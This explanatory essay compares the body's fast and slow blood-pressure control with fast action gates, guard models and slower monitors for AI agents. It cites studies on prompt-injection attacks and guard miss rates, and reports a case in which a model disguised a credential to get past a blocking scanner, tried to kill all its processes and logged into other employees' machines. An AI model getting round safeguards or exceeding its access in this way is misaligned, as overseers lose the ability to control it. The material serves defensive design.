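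The transplants are especially persuasive, because angiotensin II also tightens vessels all over the body, and one might have expected that to be enough.

### When a fast loop and a slow loop act together

The reflex limits the error at once, and the kidneys, a backup with infinite gain, remove the rest. But a strong reflex also weakens the kidneys' response, because it reduces the error that drives them, so the combination is less effective than it might seem. A simplified model illustrates this effect, but it is not an established account of the circulation.

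Let d be the change in pressure that a steady disturbance would cause without any correction. Let u be the part of it that the slow process has cancelled so far, and x the error that remains. The reflex has gain G and acts at once, so it removes a further G × x. Then x = (d − u) − Gx, which rearranges to:

**x = (d − u) ÷ (1 + G)**

The slow process adds correction at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

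**du/dt = x ÷ T**

Here du/dt is the rate at which u grows, and T is the time constant that the slow process would have without a reflex. Substituting the expression for x gives:

**du/dt = (d − u) ÷ [(1 + G)T]**

The slow correction therefore approaches d with a time constant of (1 + G)T, so a stronger reflex delays the full repair even as it reduces the immediate error. Yamasaki and colleagues estimated a gain of 5.62 for people lying flat. With that gain and a T of one day (a round number for a process that takes hours to days), the time constant is 6.6 days.

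The delay is shorter if the slow process responds to the effort of the reflex, Gx, instead of the error that the reflex has left. The rate becomes du/dt = Gx ÷ T, and the time constant becomes (1 + G)T ÷ G, or about 1.2 days. For a disturbance of 20 mmHg, the remaining error in each case is:

| Time | No reflex | Reflex, with backup driven by the error | Reflex, with backup driven by the effort |
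|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20.0 mmHg | 3.0 mmHg | 3.0 mmHg |
| 1 day | 7.4 mmHg | 2.6 mmHg | 1.3 mmHg |
| 3 days | 1.0 mmHg | 1.9 mmHg | 0.2 mmHg |
| 7 days | 0.02 mmHg | 1.0 mmHg | 0.01 mmHg |

From a little after the second day, the body without a reflex has a smaller error than the body whose reflex delays its backup. If the backup responds only to the remaining error, the reflex doesn't reduce the total error. The slow process has to build up 20 mmHg of correction, and with T at one day this always takes 20 mmHg-days of error, whether as a large error for a short time or a small one for a long time. The reflex is still valuable because it reduces a sudden drop of 20 mmHg, which could make a person faint, to one of 3 mmHg, which would not. If the backup responds to the effort instead, the total error falls to 3.6 mmHg-days.

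A backup that responds only to effort, however, never starts if the reflex fails, because G is then zero and there is no effort. A slow process that responds to the sum of error and effort avoids both problems. That sum is (1 + G)x, which equals d − u, so the time constant is T whatever the gain.

### Do the kidneys respond to the reflex's effort?

Some of the sympathetic nerves run to the kidneys. According to Zanutto and colleagues, the effects of more activity in these nerves include retention of sodium and water, narrower kidney vessels and more renin. The kidneys therefore receive both the pressure itself and a nerve signal that grows with the strength of the reflex's correction.

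The nerve signal appears to influence renin more than pressure does, at least in Beard and colleagues' model. In their equation, a rise of 0.1 in sympathetic tone increases the drive to release renin as much as a pressure drop of about 25 mmHg. During the simulated bleed, sympathetic tone rose by 0.56, equivalent to a drop of nearly 140 mmHg, while the actual pressure fell by about 7 mmHg. The exact ratio is unreliable because the equation levels off at the extremes and the estimate comes from fitting a few animal experiments. But a larger role for the nerves is consistent with the threshold that van Ochten and colleagues found. If the reflex keeps the pressure in the kidney above 93 mmHg, the kidney's pressure sensor hardly raises renin release, so any large rise has to come from other triggers, such as the nerves.

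A better test would change pressure and reflex effort in ways that have opposite effects on renin. Lohmeier, Irwin and colleagues (2004) came close to this in *Prolonged activation of the baroreflex produces sustained hypotension*. They implanted electrodes around both carotid sinuses of dogs and stimulated the reflex for seven days. The brainstem responded as if pressure were too high and reduced sympathetic activity. Mean pressure fell from 93 to 75 mmHg on the first day and stayed low for the rest of the week.

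According to Beard and colleagues' account of the data, renin activity fell by about 35 percent, and norepinephrine, the stand-in for sympathetic activity, fell by about 55 percent. Low pressure alone should have made the kidneys release more renin, retain salt and bring the pressure back up, so the reduced nerve signal evidently outweighed the low pressure. Beard and colleagues reproduced the changes in pressure, heart rate, urine output, norepinephrine and renin by adjusting only the strength of the stimulation.

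It is still uncertain whether renin rises during the first day. An earlier model by Iliescu and Lohmeier predicts that it rises at first, because blood pressure falls, and later returns to normal. They suggest that the experiment missed this rise because they took the first blood sample only after 24 hours. Beard and colleagues' model predicts no initial rise. Blood samples from the first few hours of stimulation could settle the question.

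Zanutto and colleagues report that cutting the nerves to the kidneys doesn't change blood pressure in animals whose pressure was already normal. This fits the two-loop model, in which the nerve signal affects how quickly the pressure recovers but not the level it returns to. The kidneys still respond directly to pressure, so without the nerves they reach the same balance more slowly. To detect the effect of cutting the nerves, researchers would have to disturb the pressure and time the recovery.

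The simplified model leaves out resetting. Its recovery times of 6.6 and 1.2 days are calculated for a reflex that keeps its full strength for a week, and neither was measured. As the reflex resets, it opposes the disturbance less, so more of the error reaches the kidneys, and the nerve signal to the kidneys also weakens. That signal may not fade completely, though. The review *Regulation of the renal sympathetic nerves in heart failure* cites experiments in rats and rabbits in which angiotensin II raised blood pressure and the baroreflex kept kidney nerve activity down for a sustained period.

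### What fixes the long-run pressure?

Physiologists agree on most of these mechanisms but not on which one determines a person's average blood pressure over months and years. *Baroreceptors, baroreceptor unloading, and the long-term control of blood pressure* (Thrasher, 2005) traces the argument over the role of the pressure sensors back more than 75 years.

Guyton and many others hold that the kidney sets long-term blood pressure. Digne-Malcolm, Frise and Dorrington (2016), in *How Do Antihypertensive Drugs Work?*, defend this view by arguing that salt and water can't accumulate in the body forever. Over long periods excretion has to match intake, so the pressure must settle at a level where the kidneys can excrete as much as the body takes in. They borrow a comparison with a water tank, where the water level represents blood pressure and the outflow pipe represents the kidney. The level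 rises until the outflow equals the inflow.

Inherited disease provides further support. According to *Kidney in hypertension*, nearly all the single-gene disorders with a major effect on blood pressure alter how the kidney reabsorbs salt and water. The article acknowledges a challenge from studies in which blood vessel defects seem to raise pressure without directly involving excretion by the kidney, but suggests that these defects may also have affected the kidney's vessels. That is possible, but because the kidney is full of blood vessels, the same objection could be made to almost any such study.

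The balance of intake and excretion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't identify the cause of high blood pressure. If someone pinches the tank's outflow pipe, the water rises until outflow again matches inflow. The pipe then keeps the water stable at the higher level that the pinch caused. Nerves and hormones can restrict the kidney's excretion in the same way, as Guyton's own principle allows. *Chronic Blood Pressure Control* treats the kidney's ability to excrete sodium as the set point, but also warns against reading this as a dismissal of the mechanisms outside the kidney.

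Zanutto and colleagues propose that the set point is in the brain, where the nucleus tractus solitarius receives the baroreflex signals and compares signals from the body with a reference from higher brain regions. On this view, the baroreflex only steadies the pressure in the short term, while other sensors help regulate the average. The main evidence comes from cutting nerves. Cutting either the nerves from the arterial sensors or those from the heart and lungs raised mean pressure only briefly, but when researchers cut both sets, it stayed high. Damage to the nucleus caused extreme high blood pressure in rats, which died within hours.

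These results show that the nervous system can raise the average pressure and that intact nerve signals help keep it down. They are weaker evidence for a reference signal from a higher level, since an animal that has lost most of its sensors might develop high pressure simply because nothing restrains its sympathetic nerves anymore.

Thrasher avoided part of this difficulty by leaving one sensor connected. According to *Neurocardiology*, Thrasher cut the nerves from the other arterial sensors in dogs and narrowed the artery leading to the remaining carotid sinus, so that this sensor was exposed to a lower pressure than the rest of the body. The dogs' blood pressure rose by 22 mmHg and stayed up. The rise should have faded if the sensor had fully reset to the lower pressure. Together with Lohmeier and colleagues' result, this makes it hard to argue that the baroreflex has no lasting influence.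 Both experiments used artificial signals, one from electrodes and one from a narrowed artery, so they show what a sustained signal can do, but not how large a sustained signal the reflex normally provides.

### A model with no fixed target

Beard and colleagues built their model partly because earlier ones could not test the alternatives. They object that the builders of the 1972 Guyton–Coleman model, which has about 160 variables and several hundred adjustable parameters, never published a full account of how those parameters were set. They also argue that it assumes the kidney's dominance. Their own model has 16 variables and 46 parameters, half of which they fitted to experimental data. It keeps Guyton's central assumption that pressure drives excretion.

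Even so, the model can produce high blood pressure in a body with normal kidneys. Making the model's aorta four times as stiff, roughly as in an average 75-year-old, raised mean pressure from 100 to 128 mmHg. A stiff artery stretches less at a given pressure, so its sensors fire less and the brainstem receives a signal as if pressure were low. Sympathetic tone and renin rise, and both make the kidneys excrete less at any given pressure, so the kidneys reach balance again at a higher pressure.

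The kidneys also limit the rise in blood pressure. In the simulation, blood volume fell from 1,364 to 1,050 millilitres, whereas an earlier model without volume control had predicted a mean pressure of 150 mmHg for the same age group. Beard and colleagues nevertheless conclude that long-term control works mainly through the baroreflex and the renin–angiotensin system, and that high blood pressure doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong with the kidneys.

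That conclusion partly depends on what counts as a cause. The stiff artery starts the change and the kidneys carry it out, and Beard and colleagues say the two accounts could be compatible. The simulation shows that stiff arteries could be a sufficient cause, but not that they are the usual one. Sympathetic tone normally falls when salt intake stays high, but in the model it hardly changes. Since the model attributes so much to sympathetic tone, an error there could affect what we can conclude from it about the kidneys. The data also came from dogs and rabbits, not people.

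Recent work has not settled the disagreement. *Renal TRPM3 Channels Regulate Blood Pressure via Tubuloglomerular Feedback*, published in 2025, still describes the leading model as the one based on Guyton's pressure natriuresis. In *Age and sex differences in blood pressure regulation*, also published in 2025, Watanabe, Hong and colleagues cited growing evidence that the baroreflex is critical to long-term pressure, but their own five-minute recordings were too short to test this.

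Colombari, Pedrino and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Control of Tissue Perfusion*, combine parts of both positions. They hold that resetting leaves long-term control to the kidneys and hormones, but also that nerves help sustain the high blood pressure that angiotensin II causes. Sympathetic activity can do this without rising above normal if it is higher than expected at such a high pressure, which a reset baroreflex allows. *Temporal misalignment of renal sodium transport promotes non-dipping blood pressure phenotypes* (2026) models mean pressure as the combined result of the vessels, the heart's output, blood flow through the kidneys and their handling of sodium.

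The disagreement is easier to understand if the body doesn't store a target pressure in any one place. No equation in Beard and colleagues' model contains a target of 100 mmHg. They chose parameters that would give a normal pressure, but that pressure results from salt and water intake, the kidney's response, and the levels of sympathetic tone and angiotensin II. A lasting change in any of these can change it.

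Even a neural set point could develop without a stored target pressure. *Blood pressure long term regulation* (Zanutto, Cernuschi Frías and Valentinuzzi, 2011) simulated how this might happen in a young animal. The simulated network had 50 units, each controlling the blood flow to one tissue, and started with random connection strengths. The connections changed whenever oxygen or carbon dioxide in the arterial blood was abnormal. After some early oscillation, the network settled at nerve signals that kept both gases normal. From then on, it behaved as if it were comparing incoming signals with a reference, although it had never been given a target pressure. The simulation is very simple and shows only that a set point could develop this way.

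The long-run set point may therefore emerge from the balance of several processes, like the water level in the tank, and need not be stored as a number anywhere. The brain may still hold a reference, but a steady average pressure does not prove it. Even if the set point does emerge this way, regulation depends on arterial pressure, a physical quantity that can be too high or too low and to which the sensors and kidneys respond.

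## Which controls can stop or correct an AI agent before its action takes effect?

The baroreflex always starts slightly late because the body can't delay gravity's effects while the brainstem responds, but software can hold an agent's tool call for two milliseconds or two days before carrying it out.

The deadline for these controls is therefore the moment the action takes effect. If the purchasing agent drafts a letter, a clerk can correct it at any time before it goes out. Once the bank has sent a payment, even a check that takes a tenth of a second is too late. An action gate is a check that a tool call must pass before the software carries it out. Because the action waits for the gate, a slow gate can still be in time.

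The controls of the fast layer differ in what they examine and how they respond:

| Control | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | The tool, its input values, and trusted records | Allow or block the call, or send it for approval |
| Spending or rate cap | A running total of money or calls | Block or reduce a call that would exceed the limit |
| Automatic cut-off | A count of denials or failures | Pause the agent or end its run |
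| Guard model | The call or its results, with some of the conversation | Block, give a reason for revision, add a warning, or end the run |
| Request for approval | The details on a person's screen | Pause until the person answers |

The software could also respond more mildly, by withdrawing the payment tool and letting the agent continue its searches, or by handing the rest of the task to a weaker model.

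### Permission rules

A permission rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote such rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and placed them between an agent and its tools. A call goes through only if it meets four conditions:

- at least one rule permits this type of action;
- every requirement that applies to it holds;
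- no prohibition applies to it;
- the software evaluated all of this without an error.

For a payment by the purchasing agent, the gate might require that the account number match the supplier's record and that the manager have confirmed this exact payment. If the supplier's record is missing, the gate blocks the payment. This is called failing closed: the gate blocks action when the control is broken or lacks the data it needs. Text that arrives through a tool never counts as evidence. If a supplier emails to say that the manager has already approved the new bank details, the gate still blocks the payment unless the software has its own record of the manager's confirmation.

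Sankar and colleagues tested the gate with five small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service. Without it, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed company records. With it, 1,702 calls were stopped and none of them went through. Task success was 72.7 percent without the gate and 70.9 percent when the gate also gave the agent its reasons, a difference that was not statistically significant. The proofs guarantee that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are good. In this study, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them.

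A second test, in which attackers tried to misdirect the agents, shows that the choice of rules matters a great deal. The researchers let the agents read data but not change anything. Such a rule would stop a purchasing agent from making legitimate purchases as well as fraudulent payments. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9 percent of cases instead of 57.9 percent, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changes, success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

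Rules can also require approval for unclear cases. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for its programming agent, Codex, that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Caps and cut-offs

A spending cap limits the damage without any check on whether a payment is genuine. If the purchasing agent can spend at most €6,000 a week, a thief who fully controls it can take no more than that each week. A rate cap similarly limits the number of calls, for instance to ten messages an hour. It offers little protection when a single call does all the harm, as in the PocketOS deletion.

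The running total has to include payments that are still in progress. Suppose the model issues four payment calls of €2,000 in one turn. If the software counts only completed payments, the total is still zero when it checks each call, and €8,000 leaves the account. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by reserving the amount before the tool runs, and they keep the reservation if the outcome is unknown.

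A cap can reduce a call as well as block it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the software can offer 40, provided the smaller amount still serves the task. In a test on recorded denials, this kind of repair found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls whose input values were at fault, typically in 2 milliseconds. No agent received these repairs during a run, so their effect on finished tasks is unknown.

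Automatic cut-offs respond to repeated denials. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit matters because any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that repeatedly made two forbidden requests and then a harmless one would never reach three denials in a row, but it would reach ten in total at its 14th review.

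Cut-offs also give an agent fewer chances to get past an imperfect gate. If a gate misses 17 percent of dangerous calls and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a gate that blocks a call once will tend to block it again.

### Guard models

Some decisions depend on what the user meant, which is hard to write as a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A guard model, a separate model that judges whether an agent's action or context is unsafe, can compare the action with the request.

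Developers disagree about how much information a model that reviews an agent's actions should receive. Anthropic's guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the guard to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page can't reach it. But the guard also can't tell where a value came from. If the agent took an account number from a false invoice, the guard would receive the number without the invoice, and a simple comparison with the supplier's record would work better. The Codex reviewer receives tool results and can look up missing facts, so it has more information but is also exposed to hostile text.

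Guards differ greatly in speed. The small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) took about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor to scan what a tool returned. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two larger guards. Llama Guard took 0.15 seconds to return only a verdict. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to choose between executing, asking and refusing, and it also gives a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. The agent itself took 3.75 seconds per step. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard took 0.6 seconds per call, or 2.5 seconds per task, which was about 7 percent of the total time.

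The delay grows when a guard judges smaller units of work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks programs' requests to the operating system and sends critical ones to a language model. This increased the average time for a programming task from 60 seconds to 108, whereas a rule-based alternative added almost no time. These tests used different hardware and tasks, so the figures show a range of delays but can't be used to rank the guards. None of the delays per decision would matter for an invoice due in 30 days.

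### PROACT-Agent

In *PROACT-AGENT*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to find the point at which an agent should stop. They cut recorded trajectories from four existing collections into successively longer beginnings: the request alone, then the request with the first step and its result, and so on. Four language models judged whether the agent could safely continue from each point, and a fifth settled disagreements. The researchers discarded everything after the first unsafe point, since a working guard would have ended the run there. Including adapted Chinese versions, this produced 155,780 labelled states.

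In the harder of two main tests, the guard was trained on two of the collections and tested on 3,396 states from the other two. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 95.52 percent. Its recall, the share of unsafe states it found, was 87.72 percent, so it missed about one in eight. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 91.46 percent. Models supplied the labels and no systematic human study checked them, so these scores measure agreement with those models' judgements.

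The researchers then attached the guard to a working agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the results of office, banking and travel tools. With the guard, successful attacks fell from 2,173 of 10,439 (20.82 percent) to 42 (0.40 percent). The remaining 42 were all in the travel tasks. These figures exclude attacks that aim only to make the agent fail at its task. PROACT-Agent responds to danger by ending the run, which could itself make such an attack succeed.

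That response is also the main drawback, because the guard wrongly ended 7 of 97 harmless runs. The median check took 474 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile was 976 milliseconds. On inputs longer than 6,000 tokens (word fragments), the median rose to 1.16 seconds.

PROACT-Agent belongs to the fast layer. It runs after a tool returns its result and before the agent's next step, so it isn't an action gate. If the purchasing agent opened an email with false bank details, PROACT-Agent could end the run before the agent issued the payment. But if the payment itself was the first sign of trouble, PROACT-Agent would examine it only after the money had gone, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it can't undo a completed call.

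### Two gates in daily use

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions in three tiers. A fixed list and the user's own narrow rules allow routine calls, such as reading a file. Edits inside the project folder also pass unchecked, because version control makes them easy to review. A guard model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

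The guard works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic published these results:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

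"Overeager" here means the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage removes about 810 of every 850 false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because file edits pass unchecked.

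A guard with a 17 percent miss rate can still catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers, few of whom stay careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. In a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the guard blocked 89 percent of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5 percent.

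The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people may do better when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits the concern that reviewers under pressure stop checking carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

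OpenAI took a similar approach with Codex, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewing agent that grants or refuses this approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of attempts at the main kinds of attack through hostile text.

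How much protection a gate adds also depends on how vulnerable the agent is without it. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09 percent, so there were almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. PROACT-Agent's large improvement also came with an agent that had been vulnerable to about one attack in five.

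### When danger is rare

A guard with impressive scores can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is unsafe. A guard detects 90 percent of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. Over 10,000 actions, on average:

- the one unsafe action yields 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 real catches;
- the 9,999 safe actions yield 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false alarms.

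That is about 100 false alarms for each real catch, or 111 before rounding. In general, if p is the share of actions that are unsafe, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

**false alarms per real catch = f × (1 − p) ÷ (d × p)**

Raising the detection rate d from 90 to 100 percent reduces the ratio only from 111 to 100, whereas halving f cuts it to about 56. This difference is a good reason for Anthropic's second stage, even though the stage adds misses.

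*StepShield* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that looks for rogue agent runs. When 8.1 percent of runs were rogue, 60 percent of the model's alarms were correct. The table below applies the formula to the detection and false-alarm rates of this model and the other guards. PROACT-Agent's false-alarm rate of about 3.6 percent follows from its published accuracy, precision and recall, which also imply that nearly half of its test states were unsafe.

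| Guard | Detects | False alarms | Per catch, if 1 in 100 is unsafe | Per catch, if 1 in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 1.1 | 111 |
| Claude Code, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 9.0 | 910 |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5 | 48 |
| PROACT-Agent | 87.7% | 3.6% | 4.1 | 410 |
| StepShield's model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 5.8 | 587 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Code's guard assesses single actions, PROACT-Agent assesses states, and StepShield's judge assesses whole runs. The calculation also assumes that each guard's error rates stay the same outside its test. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents in ordinary use do something unsafe, and the rate surely varies by task.

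In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found the same problem in detectors that audit finished sessions. When 2 percent of sessions contained an attack, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 percent, only 0.4 percent of its alerts would be true. In eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test sets that also included normal sessions. High precision on such a test is weak evidence of how many alerts will be true in daily use.

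The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that makes 100 calls that reach the gate has a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. If every alarm ended the run, a third of harmless tasks of this length would fail. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason, so after a false alarm the agent usually needs only one more attempt. If every alarm went to a person, almost all the alarms they saw would be false, and they might soon approve every flagged call.

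### What happens to the task after a block?

Returning a denial to the agent is useful only if the agent can find another way to proceed. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this with two fairly small open models on 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks. They compared three designs:

- The model's calls went straight to the tools.
- The same model also planned each step and, in a separate role, checked each call before the software executed it.
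- The checking role also received the company's detailed rules.

Each combination of model, task and design ran three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. After a rejection, the model could revise its call, with up to three attempts per turn. If the checker rejected all three, the software carried out the last one anyway, so the check failed open. This happened in only 28 runs.

The checks intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden calls. Yet the rate of "safe success", meaning tasks completed without breaking a rule, was below 5 percent in most settings and never above 5.3 percent. GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7 percent of airline tasks without checks and 23.3 percent with the full rules, but none of these successes were safe. The checks also multiplied the text that the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from about 21 percent of blocks in the easier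 tasks and almost none in the harder retail ones, and conclude that the agents could not work out a permitted alternative.

The effect looks less dramatic in their own figures. Runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for runs with only a rejection. These models usually failed whether or not anything blocked them. The 94 percent is also hard to reconcile with the audit of the logs, which found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without checks, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A checker that works only from the conversation text can easily miss such an invention. Sah and colleagues instead propose a fixed rule that every identifier must appear in an earlier tool result.

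Other studies report quite different recovery rates, partly because they count different things. Sankar and colleagues counted how often an agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action. Agents did so for 5.5 percent of denied actions after a bare refusal and 9.1 percent when the gate reported which rule had failed. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, because many of those actions should never have gone ahead. Trębacz and colleagues counted how often Codex found any acceptable solution after a denial, and report that it did in more than half of cases.

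In *TACT-Bench* (2026), when one guard blocked a call, the run still ended in the correct safe state 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for a stricter guard. Most of the first guard's blocks came in runs with a hostile user, where a safe ending may require little more than not doing what the user wants. With programming agents, *AgentGuard* (2026) found 55 runs in which its guardrails made the user lose useful work, and it identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining challenge.

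The Verifier Tax is good evidence that blocking an action doesn't repair a weak agent's plan. It is weaker evidence about current agents, which are far more capable than the two models in the study. Whether an agent should try again after a block, and how often, also depends on how the gate and the later controls work together.

### Check every action, or watch and step in?

In his O'Reilly article, Varun Raj argues that the strictest policy, sending every action through a gate, makes systems fragile. Delays add up over a task with many steps, false alarms block harmless work, and the gate becomes a single point of failure that slows everything behind it when it slows down. Teams then quietly bypass the controls to keep working.

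Raj proposes that software continuously record what an agent does while most actions proceed without waiting for a check. Only actions that are irreversible or cross a trust boundary would wait. If the record suggests a problem, the system would restrict the agent, for instance by removing tools or sending more decisions to a person, and would interrupt it only in rare cases.

The article offers no measurements, but evidence from elsewhere supports parts of its argument. People bypass controls that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and that almost half of the command-line version's users had created standing rules to allow shell commands. Selecting which actions to review also raises the share of reviewed actions that are unsafe. Codex's sandbox left 720 of 10,000 actions for review. If the single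 unsafe action in the worked example is among those 720, the guard raises about eight false alarms per catch instead of 111.

The case against fixed rules is weaker. Sankar and colleagues' gate examined every call and had no significant effect on task success when it explained its denials. Its proofs run when the developer builds the policy, not at each call, and the rule-based system in the AgentBouncer comparison added very little time. Raj's objection about delay applies mainly to review by language models or people. Some of the disagreement is about wording, because software must compare each call with the authorised limits to keep an agent within them on the fast path.

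Even a good record can't stop a payment to the wrong account, so payments need a gate as well as observation. A sensible arrangement for the purchasing agent would apply rules and caps to every call, and add a check by a guard model or a person when the agent pays a new account or writes to a new supplier. Searches could run with only the rules and caps. Claude Code and Codex both follow roughly this pattern.

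The guard is still a single point of failure, so someone must decide what happens when it doesn't respond. Failing closed stops the work, while failing open lets an unchecked payment through. OpenAI reports a timeout to the agent separately from a denial and notes that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Failing closed seems clearly better for an irreversible payment, since a late payment costs less than a stolen one, but failing open may be better for a search.

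Selective checking also works only if it covers the dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. Catching this requires monitoring the whole trajectory, and some harm may already have happened by the time the monitor raises an alarm.

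## What slower corrections follow, and how long do they take?

Suppose the firm lets its purchasing agent edit supplier records as well as pay invoices. The agent reads a thief's email giving new bank details for a supplier, updates the supplier's record to match, and then pays an invoice. Every step passes its check, and the action gate lets the payment go to the thief because the account number matches the updated record.

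The baroreflex can't replace lost blood, and a gate can't recover a payment that it has already allowed. Both jobs fall to slower processes. In the slow layer of agent controls, these range from monitors that respond in minutes to retraining that takes months:

| Control | Usual time | What it can do that a check on one action can't |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory monitoring | Minutes | Recognise harmless-looking steps that add up to harm |
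| Human review | Minutes to hours | Find out facts that are in no log, such as what the manager meant |
| Pause or shutdown | Up to hours, including the decision | Prevent all further actions, including kinds that nobody wrote a rule against |
| Rollback and revoked access | Hours | Reverse some completed actions and cancel the agent's credentials |
| New rules and guard updates | Days | Block the same failure next time |
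| Retraining and new evaluations | Weeks or months | Change what the agent tends to do, and test for the failure before release |

The times are rough guides, based on a few published cases and on ordinary practice, and they overlap.

### Steps that pass one by one

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When a small group inside OpenAI began to use it, they saw behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

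In one case, the model had a problem to solve and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that evaluated the submissions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

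The scanner was a kind of action gate, and its first decision was correct. But a check that examines each command separately cannot connect a second attempt with the first. OpenAI concluded that a safety system must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the growing trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore delays the work, whereas one from PROACT-Agent ends the run and the whole task is lost. Such a monitor could link the purchasing agent's payment to the earlier edit and detect that the new account number came only from an email.

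To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones that got through to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. The company already knew about these situations, so the replays are better evidence that the old failures won't recur than that the monitor will detect new ones.

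The label "low severity" deserves some caution too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model logged in to its user's other machines and tried to enter some of other employees' machines, without a good reason. The harm was small in both cases, but in the first that seems to have been luck.

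OpenAI restored limited access after this test. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, though OpenAI might not know about a circumvention that the monitor missed.

### From an alert to a human decision

A person can check facts outside the log. If the monitor flags the change of bank details, a clerk can phone the supplier on a number the firm already had and ask whether the change is real. Analysis of the trajectory cannot replace that call. However, people take time to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do.

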